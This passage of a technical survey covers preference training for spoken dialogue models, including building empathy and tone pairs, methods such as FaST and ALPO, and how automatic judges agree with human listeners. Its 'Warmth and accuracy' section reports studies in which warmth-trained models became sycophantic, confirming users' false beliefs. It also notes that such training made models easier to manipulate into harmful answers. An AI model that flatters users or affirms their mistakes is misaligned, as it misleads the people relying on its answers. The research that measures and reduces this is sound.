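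### Working from ten examples

A company that needs a model for a narrow use, such as taking coffee orders, may have only a handful of preference pairs. Thonet, Rozen and Besacier (2026), in *Ready to Speak*, compared several methods using 10 or 100 pairs. In each pair, the chosen reply was easy to read aloud and the rejected one contained symbols, abbreviations or web addresses. They scored the trained models separately on helpfulness and suitability for speech.

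The method that worked best with ten pairs, FaST, isn't ordinary DPO. A large language model reads the pairs and lists 40 features on which the replies differ, such as "use of numeric formatting". Another model scores each reply from 1 to 5 on every feature. The method then learns one weight per feature, so that the total

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{f=1}^{40} \lambda_f\, \phi_f(x,y)$$

is higher for the chosen replies, where $\phi_f$ is the score on feature $f$ and $\lambda_f$ its weight. Finally, the model being trained generates new replies, and SFT teaches it to reproduce those with the highest totals.

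For the coffee shop, with all 100 training pairs, numeric formatting had a weight of −0.50 and spelled-out numbers had a weight of 0.33. Suppose a reply with "$3.45" scores 5 for numeric formatting and 1 for spelled-out numbers, for a total of −2.17. A reply with the price in words scores 1 and 5, for a total of 1.15. If nothing else differs, the gap of 3.32 means the second reply has a 97% chance of being preferred.

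With ten coffee-shop pairs, this scoring function picked the preferred reply in 96% of unseen pairs, compared with 87% for an ordinary reward model. The trained model had the best balance of helpfulness and suitability for speech in most tests. With 100 pairs, plain SFT was about as good. Fourteen people rated how natural the coffee-shop replies sounded, on a scale from 0 to 100. FaST scored 68, DPO 56 and prompting 51, while the dataset's chosen replies scored 95.

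The sample replies suggest why DPO did less well. Asked the price of banana bread, the DPO model still wrote "$3.45" but added a cheerful remark about when to eat it. The chosen replies in this dataset were both chattier and free of symbols, and in this case the model seems to have learned only the chattiness. FaST made a different mistake, giving the price as "three point forty-five dollars", which contains no symbols but isn't how people say prices.

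FaST also learned a bias towards length, because the chosen replies were usually longer. It gave conciseness a weight of −0.12 on the coffee shop dataset and brevity a weight of −0.25 on a recipe dataset. Thonet and colleagues point out that a developer can set these weights to zero. DPO has no such weights, so the developer has to correct the preference pairs instead.

### When the two labels disagree

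The noisy question about fifty miles has now produced three replies:

| Reply | Heard "fifty" | One sentence |
|---|---|---|
| A: "Fifty miles is about eighty kilometres." | yes | yes |
| B: "Fifteen miles is about twenty-four kilometres." | no | yes |
| C: "Fifty miles is about eighty kilometres. To convert it yourself, multiply by eight and divide by five." | yes | no |

Reply A answers the right question and meets the sentence limit, B meets only the limit, and C only answers the right question. The robustness pair ranks A over B, and the instruction-following pair ranks A over C, so the two pairs don't conflict. But if A isn't among the sampled replies, the developer has to compare B with C. A robustness judge ranks C higher, while a program that counts sentences ranks B higher. If both labels go into the pool, they cancel out, and the model doesn't learn which of the two is better.

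One option is to keep only the pairs on which the labels don't conflict. *LatinX* (2025), a multilingual speech synthesiser, generated five recordings of each text, formed every possible pair, and labelled a pair only if one recording dominated the other on intelligibility and similarity to the speaker's voice. In the table, this rule would keep A over B and A over C and drop B against C. The resulting labels are consistent, but the training data contains no examples of conflict between the objectives.

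It is often better to apply these two objectives in order. A one-sentence answer to the wrong question is useless, so the developer can first check whether each reply shows that the model heard the user correctly. Comparing compliance with instructions only among the replies that pass makes C preferred to B.

That order doesn't cover every case. If the noise is loud, a fourth reply might ask, "Did you say fifteen or fifty?" Someone judging instruction-following from a clean transcript will prefer A, because the fourth reply doesn't answer the user's plain question. Someone who has heard the recording may prefer the fourth reply, because the model couldn't tell which number the user said.

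## Building preference pairs for empathy in words and in voice

To reply with empathy, a spoken dialogue model has to hear how the user feels, choose words that suit the feeling, and speak them in a suitable tone. For example, "They've moved my interview to tomorrow" can be good or bad news, depending on how the user says it. Each of the three abilities needs its own kind of preference pair.

| Ability | User's tone | Chosen reply | Rejected reply |
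|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | frightened | "That's short notice. Shall we prepare together?" | "Great, not long to wait now!" |
| Hearing | delighted | "Great, not long to wait now!" | "That's short notice. Shall we prepare together?" |
| Words | frightened | "That's short notice. Shall we prepare together?" | "I'm sorry to hear that. It sounds like you're worried." |
| Voice | frightened | "That's short notice. Shall we prepare together?" (calm and warm) | The same words (bright and brisk) |

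The two hearing pairs reverse the labels on the same two replies, as the matched recordings of interruptions do, so the model has to use the caller's voice to choose between them. The other two pairs can't teach this, because a model could satisfy both by comforting every caller, including the delighted one. As with the Switchboard pairs, the words pair trains only the text tokens and the voice pair only the speech tokens.

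### Hearing a feeling and acting on it

Recognising a tone of voice doesn't guarantee a suitable reply. In *ParaBridge*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-Omni-thinking correctly answered about 53% of multiple-choice questions about emotion and other cues in the voice. They then tested it on VoxSafeBench, which checks whether such cues change the reply to an ordinary request. The model adapted its answer only 6% of the time when a child asked about something risky, such as using a kitchen knife, and never on the requests where the speaker's emotion mattered.

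A short reminder to pay attention to the voice raised the emotion score from 0% to 29%, and the average over all the tasks from 14.6% to 29.0%, so the model could already detect some of these cues. To make the reminder unnecessary, Wang and colleagues had the model reply without it, then moved its next-token probabilities towards those the same model gave with the reminder. This raised the average to 40.3%. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions about vocal cues hardly changed, so the model had learned to use the cues it already detected. Its score on EchoMind, a test of empathetic dialogue, rose from 3.27 to 3.92 out of 5, but the original model scored 4.31 with the reminder.

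They didn't try DPO, but their results with GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method, show a risk for anyone collecting pairs. They had to sample replies with the reminder because good replies without it were too rare, and the trained model scored 35.5% with the reminder but only 15.7% without it. A developer using DPO could take the chosen reply from the model with the reminder and the rejected reply from the same model without it, then leave the reminder out of the training input. The closest method they tested was SFT on the best replies sampled with the reminder, which reached 31.6%.

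### The same words in two tones

The contrast between tones only works if the words don't give the answer away. Suppose the words alone point to the right reply for a share $p$ of the recordings. A model that ignores the voice can then reduce its average DPO loss to

$$-p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

With evenly balanced tones, $p$ is 0.5 and this loss is 0.69, the same as at the start of training. If $p$ is 0.9, the loss is 0.33, so the model can remove more than half of the initial loss without using the voice.

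Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025) designed the benchmark in *ParaS2S* to avoid this problem. Each of its synthetic requests has neutral wording and comes in two contrasting styles that call for different replies. In one example, the user says the city plans to build a mall near their house. The model should share the excitement if the user sounds happy, but ask about their concerns if they sound angry. Other requests vary sarcasm, age or gender. The benchmark also includes real recordings from two emotion datasets, IEMOCAP and MELD.

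The tested models often scored 5 for one tone and 1 for the other on a scale from 1 to 5, which averages 3. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 3.37 and GPT-4o's audio model scored 3.40. A pipeline that passed on only the transcript scored 3.18, so audio input gave these 2025 models little benefit.

Like the model, the judge can infer tone from the words instead of the voice. Gpt-audio often did this when Yang and colleagues asked it to score pairs of recordings directly, and its scores had a correlation of 0.62 with human ratings. They therefore split the task between several models. Separate recognisers identify the user's emotion, sarcasm, age and gender, another model describes the tone of the reply, and a text model scores how well everything fits. Yang and colleagues trained the recognisers on identical sentences spoken in different styles, a method they call PolyTone, so that the words alone would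 not reveal the style. The correlation rose to 0.72, compared with 0.70 for recognisers trained without repeated sentences. It reached 0.78 when the judge received the true labels for the user's speech.

They then trained Kimi-Audio in three steps. First, they used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example dialogues so that its replies would vary. Next, they generated 32 replies to each of up to 10,000 prompts with the model and trained a faster reward model on the judge's scores for those replies. Finally, they trained Kimi-Audio with GRPO, using the reward model to score new replies.

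| Kimi-Audio | Synthetic requests | Real recordings | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.89 | 1.27 | 2.35 |
| After SFT | 4.08 | 3.71 | 3.96 |
| After GRPO | 4.44 | 4.16 | 4.38 |

The reward model learned from a version of the judge that produced these scores, so some of the gain may reflect that judge's preferences. But human ratings also favoured GRPO over SFT. SFT followed by GRPO did better with 20 hours of example dialogues than SFT alone did with 100 hours. GRPO brought no improvement with only five hours, because the model produced too few good replies for the reward model to learn from.

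Yang and colleagues mention that the scored replies could also supply DPO pairs, but they leave this to future work. Such pairs would mix errors in the words with errors in the voice, because each reply gets a single score for both.

### Finding the right words

Preference training for empathetic wording predates most of the work on spoken replies. Kim, Park and Ro (2024), in *Empathetic Response in Audio-Visual Conversations Using Emotion Preference Optimization and MambaCompressor*, built a chatbot that took in the user's voice and face and answered in text. The chosen reply came from the recorded conversation. To produce the rejected reply, a language model answered the same remark seven times, each time as if the speaker felt a different emotion, and an emotion classifier picked the answer least like the real one. Kim and colleagues call the rejected reply a counter-emotional response.

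Their loss differs from DPO in having no reference model. It scores a reply by its average log-probability per token and requires the chosen reply to win by a margin $\gamma$:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x), \qquad \ell = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-\gamma\big)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Training used $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ and added the usual SFT loss. If the average log-probability is −1.0 for the chosen reply and −1.5 for the rejected one, the difference in $r$ is 1.0, subtracting the margin $\gamma$ leaves 0.5, and the preference loss is 0.47. Averaging over tokens prevents a sympathetic reply from scoring lower just because it is longer.

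On IEMOCAP, this training raised the emotional similarity between the model's replies and the recorded ones from 0.525 to 0.593. This measure uses the same kind of classifier that selected the rejected replies, so it is likely to favour the method. People also rated the chatbot as more empathetic than the competing systems.

However, a recorded reply may be a poor example of empathy. IEMOCAP contains acted scenes, and MELD consists of dialogue from the sitcom *Friends*. *ER-EDF* (2026) describes rewriting the replies in both datasets to be more empathetic, and people preferred the new versions in 83.8 to 87.9% of comparisons. They preferred empathy expressed naturally within the reply for IEMOCAP's longer conversations, and an explicit acknowledgement of the feeling for MELD's quick exchanges. A model trained on preference labels from one setting may therefore learn the wrong style for another.

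The opposite fault is relying on stock phrases. In *From Generic Empathy to Personalized Emotional Support*, Ye, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that text models fine-tuned on supportive conversations kept using openings such as "It sounds like" and "I'm sorry to hear that". To build preference pairs, they had the model answer a user, summarise what it could infer about the user's personality, situation and feelings, and then rewrite its answer accordingly. They used the first answer as the rejected response and the rewrite as the chosen one. They trained the model on these pairs with DPO plus an SFT loss, then repeated the process with the improved model.

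In conversations with 50 students, the trained Llama 3 model got higher ratings than the SFT model, especially for engagement, helpfulness and information. The method needs no human labels, but it assumes that a rewritten reply is better than the first attempt. For spoken dialogue, the summary would also have to include the user's tone, which a transcript leaves out.

### Finding the right voice

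Recordings of actors provide ready-made pairs. In the Emotional Speech Dataset, the same speakers read identical sentences with different emotions. *FlexiVoice* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this dataset to train a speech synthesiser, following an earlier method called Emo-DPO. The input is a sentence, a neutral clip of the speaker and an instruction, such as to sound happy. In that case, the happy recording is the chosen output, and a recording of the same sentence in an angry voice is the rejected one. The dataset already includes the recordings and their emotion labels, so nobody has to sample or judge outputs.

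After this stage, FlexiVoice followed emotional instructions well when the clip was neutral, but sad words or a sad clip could still interfere with an instruction to sound happy. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by training it with GRPO on deliberately conflicting inputs, with one reward for the right emotion and another for keeping the speaker's identity.

A dialogue model has the harder task of deciding how to sound, and actors' emotions cover few of the tones it needs. An angry caller wants a calm or apologetic answer, not an angry one. Yang and colleagues found that their judge's scores correlated less well with human ratings when it was given an emotion label (0.73) than when it was given no information about the reply's voice (0.76). The correlation was highest, at 0.78, when the judge was given a description of the reply's tone, such as "reassuring". The emotion pairs built by Arora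 and colleagues also compared emotions rather than tones, and they didn't prevent a poorer emotional match under joint training.

### ParaIntent: pairs that vary the strength of an emotion

*Towards More Expressive Spoken LLMs* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) is the most direct comparison so far of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning for emotional spoken replies. Its Chinese dataset, ParaIntent, groups 14 user intents under four goals: adversarial interaction, distress support, functional assistance and social expression. Each intent has its own aim for the reply and a target emotion for the voice, so the reply doesn't simply copy the user's mood.

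Half the requests state the intent explicitly, and half rely more on the voice to convey it. For example, "I'm furious that my parcel is late" is explicit, while "My parcel still hasn't come" could be a complaint or a neutral remark. The language model GLM-5 wrote the requests and replies, and a speech synthesiser converted them to audio. This produced 140,000 training examples and 14,000 test examples. Five trained speakers recorded another 4,200 test examples.

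For each reply, the synthesiser made two recordings with the target emotion at different strengths, one to be chosen and the other rejected. These pairs train the model in how strongly to express an emotion, but not in recognising the user's emotion, choosing better words or picking a different emotion for the voice.

#### Separate signals for words and voice

Lin and colleagues also compared two forms of online reinforcement learning. In standard GRPO, the model generates several replies to one request, and each reply gets a total reward. A reply's advantage is its total reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes every text and speech token in an above-average reply more likely. When Lin and colleagues gave the voice a larger weight in the total reward, the emotion scores improved but the text got worse.

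Their alternative, acoustic-lexical decoupled policy optimisation (ALPO), calculates an advantage for each kind of reward separately:

$$A_g^k = \frac{R_g^k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $R_g^k$ is the reward of reply $g$ for $k$, which is either its text, its speech or its format, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the group's mean and standard deviation for that reward. The text advantage applies only to text tokens, the speech advantage only to speech tokens, and the format advantage to the tokens that mark the structure of the output. For token $t$ of kind $k$ in reply $g$, the training signal is

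$$s_{g,t}^k = \min\big(\rho_{g,t}A_g^k,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{g,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_g^k\big)$$

where $\rho_{g,t}$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model produced the reply. The clip function keeps this ratio near 1, so that no reply changes the model too much at once. ALPO averages the signal over the tokens of each kind in a reply, then over the replies in the group. The loss for that kind is minus this average, and training minimises the sum of the three losses.

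Suppose a group contains two replies to the caller who needs a train to a funeral. The first has kind words in a flat voice, with rewards of 0.9 for text and 0.4 for speech. The second is curt but gently spoken, with rewards of 0.5 and 0.8. Both total 1.3, so with equal weights GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, and the comparison provides no training signal. ALPO gives the first reply advantages of +1 for text and −1 for speech, and the second −1 and +1, so it can reinforce the first reply's words and the second's voice. DPO can also keep the two signals apart by using separate pairs for words and voice.

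#### Results on synthetic and recorded speech

All the trained versions are based on Step-Audio-2-mini. In each table cell, the first number is for synthetic requests and the second is for human recordings. The first four measures run from 0 to 100, and the listeners' ratings from 0 to 5.

| Model | Intent fulfilment | Response quality | Emotion accuracy | Emotion similarity | Listeners' rating |
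|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 41.5 / 37.2 | 45.9 / 40.0 | 57.9 / 45.9 | 42.2 / 41.9 | 0.66 / 0.65 |
| SFT | 91.7 / 79.1 | 84.0 / 73.8 | 88.1 / 66.2 | 43.0 / 42.4 | 3.90 / 3.54 |
| DPO | 91.3 / 82.4 | 83.5 / 72.4 | 89.2 / 71.3 | 45.3 / 44.7 | 4.15 / 4.05 |
| GRPO | 92.0 / 79.7 | 84.6 / 74.4 | 87.4 / 69.3 | 49.4 / 48.7 | 4.32 / 4.24 |
| ALPO | 92.3 / 81.6 | 85.5 / 77.8 | 88.7 / 71.8 | 51.9 / 51.3 | 4.78 / 4.72 |

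The first two measures concern the text. Emotion accuracy is how often an audio model recognises the target emotion in the spoken reply. Emotion similarity compares the voice with a reference recording and with typical examples of the target emotion.

SFT produced most of the improvement over the base model, especially in the words. DPO mainly changed the voice, as expected when both responses in a pair have the same text. Compared with SFT, DPO raised both emotion scores on both test sets but slightly lowered response quality. Intent fulfilment rose by 3.3 points on the human recordings but not on the synthetic ones. Since the pairs contained no preference about wording, this rise may be due to chance.

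ALPO scored higher than GRPO on every measure and got the best ratings from listeners. The comparison with DPO is uneven, though, because GRPO and ALPO had rewards for both text and speech, while DPO had only pairs comparing emotional strength. The speech reward was also the same emotion similarity score used in the evaluation. On emotion accuracy, which none of the methods used as a reward, DPO and ALPO score about the same. A fairer test would give DPO a second set of pairs that compare the texts.

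Lin and colleagues saw no clear gain from calculating the two advantages separately while still applying both to every token. Results improved when they also applied each advantage only to its own tokens. They also tried the hybrid method from *WavAlign*, which uses reinforcement learning for text tokens and SFT for both kinds of token. Its emotion accuracy on synthetic requests was 72.9, well below that of SFT alone.

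In another test, Lin and colleagues resynthesised 2,500 requests in a neutral voice, keeping the words. For the models trained with SFT, GRPO and ALPO, intent fulfilment fell by 15 to 18 points on explicit requests and by 40 to 41 points on implicit ones. The models therefore relied heavily on the user's tone when requests were implicit. The falls were nearly the same for all three, which suggests that they had learned to use tone from SFT and that reinforcement learning added little.

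Each model comes from one training run, and the listeners rated only 50 synthetic and 50 recorded examples. All the conversations have a single turn, and even the human recordings follow a script.

### Warmth and accuracy

Rewarding empathy could also make a model less truthful. People often soften bad news or avoid contradicting someone who is upset, and a model may learn these habits from examples of warmth. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with users even when they are wrong.

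The main evidence comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher published in *Nature* in 2026. They took 1,617 real conversations with a chatbot and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing their content. They then used SFT to train five text models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

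The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on all four sets of questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points, but it was 11.9 when the user expressed sadness and 11 when the user stated a false belief.

To check whether fine-tuning itself had reduced accuracy, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with cold, direct replies. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. Telling models to be warm in a system prompt also reduced accuracy, though less consistently. The title of their 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, was more categorical than the published one. They acknowledge that other ways of training warmth may have different effects.

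#### Disagreement over the cause

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, blame the training data instead. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same source, using either the original replies or warm versions. Training on the original replies often did as much harm as training on the warm ones, or more. On common falsehoods, for instance, Llama's accuracy fell from 74% to 65% with either version.

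They also built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that matched the test tasks more closely. Every reply was warm in one version, while the tone suited the task in the other. For example, it was direct for mathematics, firm when the user was wrong and warm for emotional support. The table gives scores on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

| Training data | Llama | Qwen3 | DeepSeek |
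|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 31% | 68% |
| General conversations, original replies | 34% | 63% | 42% |
| General conversations, warm replies | 42% | 65% | 57% |
| Matched tasks, warm replies | 27% | 22% | 55% |
| Matched tasks, suitable tone | 42% | 51% | 62% |

With general conversations, the warm replies did better than the original ones, which supports Shi and colleagues. With matched tasks, replies that were always warm did worse than replies with a suitable tone on all three models. The prompts were the same and GPT-4o wrote both sets of replies, so the choice of tone seems to matter here. The test has only 125 questions, and the difference for DeepSeek could be due to chance.

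The two studies may disagree partly because their models differ in size. The cold-reply test by Ibrahim and colleagues used models with at least 32 billion parameters, while Shi and colleagues trained small models on about ten times as many conversations. Small models may forget more during fine-tuning, whatever the tone of the replies. In the *Nature* study, the 8-billion-parameter model was the only one to lose general knowledge.

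Shi and colleagues can say little about sycophancy because their models started out agreeing with users in over 93% of the test cases and had little room to get worse. They also tried reinforcement learning with a reward for empathy, which is closer to preference training than SFT is. In this single run on one model, empathy improved, but factual recall and honesty fell.

Findings also conflict on harmful requests. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm and original models refused them at similar rates, but *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that warmth training made models easier to manipulate into harmful answers. Cheung and Yang propose training on examples in which disagreeable users receive warm, calming replies, so that warmth doesn't always accompany agreement.

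#### Pairs that reward both

Training only against agreement can make a model withhold validation that the user deserves. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models on 390 scenarios that invite sycophancy and 110 in which the user deserves some validation. A system prompt that put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in every model, but it also made every model fail more often to give deserved validation.

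Preference pairs can address both faults. Suppose a user says in a miserable voice, "My exam's tomorrow. Antibiotics will clear up this cold by then, won't they?"

- **Reply A:** "I'm sorry, that's rotten timing. Antibiotics don't work on colds, but rest may help."
- **Reply B:** "I'm sorry, that's rotten timing. Yes, you should be fine by morning."
- **Reply C:** "No. Antibiotics don't work on colds."

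Preferring A to B teaches the model accuracy without penalising warmth, and preferring A to C teaches it warmth without rewarding a false answer. Pairing B with C is dangerous because a judge of empathy would probably prefer B, and DPO would then train the model to confirm the user's mistake. Checking the facts before comparing empathy removes such pairs. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together or using examples of warm but honest disagreement, but they didn't test either approach.

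With speech, a developer can also keep the words of reply A and prefer a gentle recording of them to a flat one. This rewards warmth without rewarding any change to the facts. However, text and speech often share weights, so the developer still needs to check the model's answers after training.

The closest existing test in speech is SYAUDIO, a set of 4,319 audio questions from *Hearing is Believing* (Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues, 2026). Yao and colleagues asked five audio models questions, then had the user object or suggest another answer. One score is the share of correct answers that a model abandons under misleading pressure, and another is the share of wrong answers that it fixes after a valid correction. Both are needed because a model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score on the first. Planting a false claim in the question had the largest average effect.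 The study didn't train any model to be warmer, so its results can't show whether warmth makes spoken answers less accurate. Running the same questions before and after empathy training would test that.

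## Automatic judges and how far they agree with people

Machines label most of the preference pairs in this field, mainly because DPO needs so many. Arora and colleagues, for example, used 165,700 pairs. Listening tests on that scale are possible but slow. Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, paid listeners $3.33 for a session of about 30 comparisons. At that rate, getting three judgements on each of Arora and colleagues' pairs would take over 16,000 sessions and cost about $55,000. The developer would also need new judgements whenever training changed the model's replies.

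### What each kind of judge can miss

Developers use both judge models and simpler automatic measures to score replies.

| Judge | What it assesses | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Text model reading a transcript | Meaning, accuracy, compliance with instructions | Tone, pronunciation and pauses |
| UTMOS | Naturalness of a recording | Whether the answer is right and the delivery suits the conversation |
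| Word error rate | Whether a speech recogniser can make out the words | Wrong answers, flat or unsuitable delivery |
| Emotion similarity | Closeness to a reference emotion | Whether that emotion suits the reply |
| Speech model listening to the reply | Words and voice together | Often the tone, because it relies on the words |

If the dialogue model writes text before it speaks, a text judge can read that text but can't detect mispronunciations in the audio. If the judge reads a transcript of the audio instead, speech recognition errors can distort its judgement. *SageLM* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which Whisper transcribed Kimi-Audio's replies badly because of their speed and intonation, and GPT-4o, working from the transcripts, then wrongly favoured Qwen2.5-Omni's replies.

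Girard and colleagues tested UTMOS on 120 lines that actors had improvised as customer-service staff. Six commercial synthesisers spoke the same lines, and listeners heard the customer's previous remark followed by two versions of the reply. Half the listeners chose the version that sounded more like a real person, and the other half chose the one they would rather talk to.

When listeners compared two synthetic versions, they were less likely to judge the one with the higher UTMOS score as more human. UTMOS also didn't predict which version they would rather talk to. It rated the actors below every synthesiser, although listeners found the actors the most human. Its successor, UTMOSv2, failed in the same ways. The listeners heard everything through a simulated telephone line, but the results were similar when Girard and colleagues computed the scores on the original audio.

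These were polished commercial voices, so UTMOS may still catch badly damaged speech. But the result raises doubts about the audio-quality pairs from Switchboard, because they also compare recordings of the same words in telephone voices. Simpler measures did better in this test. Both groups of listeners tended to choose faster speech with fewer pauses between clauses, and those choosing whom to talk to also favoured more varied pitch.

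*Motion-Omni* (2026), which describes a model that produces speech and body movement together, adds UTMOSv2 to its tests because word error rate measures only intelligibility. The paper notes that UTMOSv2 doesn't replace a listening test.

In *SpeechCritic*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested which automatic measures predict people's choices. Native Japanese speakers compared pairs of Japanese recordings with an English original and, for each of five qualities, chose the better recording or marked a tie. They scored each measure by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the three possible answers. On timing, a baseline that used only the frequency of each answer scored 18.6%, and measures of duration and rhythm raised this to 54.7%. For pronunciation, the character error rate raised the score from 26.7% to 50.6%. The best measure of emotion reached only 36.0%, up from 19.2%, and no measure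 they tried beat the baseline at detecting audio artefacts.

### Speech models as judges

Many judges that receive audio rely on the words, although they could in principle assess everything a listener does. Yang and colleagues therefore split their judge into several models.

Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, played judges a sentence spoken in one of two emotions and asked which of two replies suited it. Guessing would be right half the time. Gemini-3-Pro, the best of eleven judges, chose correctly 55.2% of the time, or 65.3% with a reminder to attend to emotion. When it heard the sentence in both emotions and had to match each recording to a reply, it scored 84.3% without the reminder and 91.0% with it. A developer building preference pairs in which the better reply depends on tone of voice could therefore play the judge both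 recordings at once, though most of the other judges stayed near 50% even when they heard both.

Differences in wording also interfere with a judge's comparison of two replies. *ParaPairAudioBench* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges can pick which of two recordings better matches a request, such as to whisper. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 83.8% of the time when both recordings had the same words, but only 36.6% when the words differed. People scored about 86% in both cases. This is another reason to keep the words the same in preference pairs about the voice.

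Judges also tend to pick a winner when there isn't one. When neither recording stressed the requested word, Gemini 2.5 Flash called a tie in 19.3% of cases, compared with 76.0% for people. The average accuracy of SpeechJudge, a model trained to compare naturalness, changed by 29.4 percentage points depending on whether the better recording came first or second.

Some preferences have little to do with quality. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), all five judges that compared pairs tended to favour the louder of two otherwise identical recordings. With a difference of 6 decibels, the louder one won 57.8% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Listeners favoured it 61.2% of the time, but turning up the volume doesn't make a reply better. Judges also favoured the wordier of two sentences with the same meaning 70.7% of the time, while listeners did so 54.7% of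 the time. Judges chose happy speech over neutral speech slightly more often than not, but listeners chose it 40.7% of the time. The human figures are approximate because they come from 15 listeners and 60 pairs.

### Judges trained for spoken dialogue

#### SageLM: a verdict and a reason for each aspect

SageLM compares two spoken replies to a written request on five aspects: truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness, following instructions, and following instructions about the voice. For each aspect, it gives a verdict of win, loss or tie and a written reason.

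Ge and colleagues trained the judge from Qwen2.5-Omni with SFT in two stages. The first used 316,544 examples about content, made by having seven speech synthesisers read out the labelled replies in UltraFeedback. The second added 4,270 examples about the voice, in which a synthesiser used the right or wrong emotion, gender or cartoon character. They also tried GRPO with a reward for correct scores, but the model's explanation contradicted its score in 39 of 100 sampled cases. Training it to reproduce both verdicts and reasons worked better.

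On 728 test examples about content, SageLM agreed with human labels 82.8% of the time, against 75.4% for GPT-4o reading Whisper transcripts. These figures give half credit when either the model's verdict or the human label, but not both, is a tie. With only exact matches counted, agreement was 71.3% for SageLM and 61.3% for GPT-4o. When the order of the two replies was swapped, SageLM's verdicts on content stayed the same 85% of the time.

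The judge picked the recording with the better emotion in 95.8% of test cases, but this test was easy because the wrong recording was usually neutral or had an opposite emotion, such as sadness instead of happiness. Two recordings of the same reply by one dialogue model usually differ much less.

#### SDiaReward: prosody and colloquial speech

In *SDiaReward*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to score whole conversations, using 11,630 pairs of spoken dialogues. In 9,380 of them, the chosen version is a real conversation from YouTube, the sitcom *Friends* or a studio, and the rejected version is the same words spoken by a synthesiser. The other 2,250 contrast a dialogue in written style with a rewrite that has fillers, fragments and other features of casual speech. The same synthesiser reads both versions, so the model can't tell them apart by sound quality.

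With $r^+$ and $r^-$ for the scores of the chosen and rejected conversations, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(r^+ - r^-) + \lambda\,(r^+ + r^-)^2$$

The first term, the Bradley–Terry loss, depends only on the difference between the scores, so both could drift upwards together. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, pulls them towards zero. The average score of the chosen conversations rose to about 5 without the second term and was 0.32 with it.

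The table shows how often various judges picked the labelled winner in unseen pairs.

| Judge | Real or synthetic speech | Colloquial or written style |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio | 51.1% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.6% | 98.8% |
| Pipeline using transcripts and GPT-4o | 55.4% | 75.2% |
| SageLM | 50.8% | 49.6% |
| SDiaReward | 96.6% | 97.2% |

SageLM did no better than chance, despite scoring high on its own test. It had learned to compare single replies and recognise broad categories of voice, and neither skill helps much here. Developers should therefore test a judge on the kind of pair it will label.

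SDiaReward's own score needs similar care. When three people rated each of 20 random pairs, they agreed with the dataset's labels only 76.7% of the time. The model matches the labels more often than people do, perhaps because it has learned to recognise real recordings whether or not they are better to listen to. In the customer-service test, listeners would rather have talked to a synthetic voice than the actor in 36% of comparisons.

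In DPO, the dialogue model generates every candidate reply, so the judge has to choose the better of two synthetic replies, although most of its training was on telling real speech from synthetic. There is some evidence that it can compare synthetic speech, since it gave higher scores to a synthesiser that takes the conversation into account than to one that reads each sentence separately. But Lu and colleagues haven't yet used it for DPO, and they warn that training could exploit its sensitivity to recording conditions.

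#### The dual-axis model: meaning and turn-taking

*Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a judge for full-duplex conversations. The judge receives the user's and the dialogue model's speech on separate tracks, then writes one analysis of the content and another of the timing. It gives a score of 1 if both are acceptable and 0 otherwise.

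Training started from Qwen2.5-Omni and had three stages. The model first learned to find speakers, silences, overlaps and interruptions from 4,904 examples. It then learned to reproduce 2,670 analyses that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote with access to the exact timings and transcripts. The last stage used GRPO to reward correct scores on 3,513 synthetic conversations and 389 real ones.

The finished judge was right on 98.5% of synthetic conversations like those in its training data and 96.1% of synthetic conversations built from other sources. It was right on 77.3% of real conversations between people and machines, compared with 68.2% for GPT-4o, but that test has only 44 conversations, so the difference is four conversations. When the last training stage included no real conversations, the judge got only 56.8% of the real ones right, though its accuracy on synthetic ones barely changed.

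On 53 conversations between people, GPT-4o was more accurate than the dual-axis judge (92.5% to 86.8%). The dual-axis judge had a slightly higher macro-F1 (0.69 to 0.65), a measure that gives good and bad conversations equal weight.

The judge's single score limits its use for building preference pairs. If two replies both score 1, neither wins. If both score 0, they may have failed in different ways, one with good content at the wrong moment and the other with a well-timed mistake. The judge's developers suggest using its separate analyses to score each objective in future work. They haven't yet trained a dialogue model with the judge.

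#### WavReward

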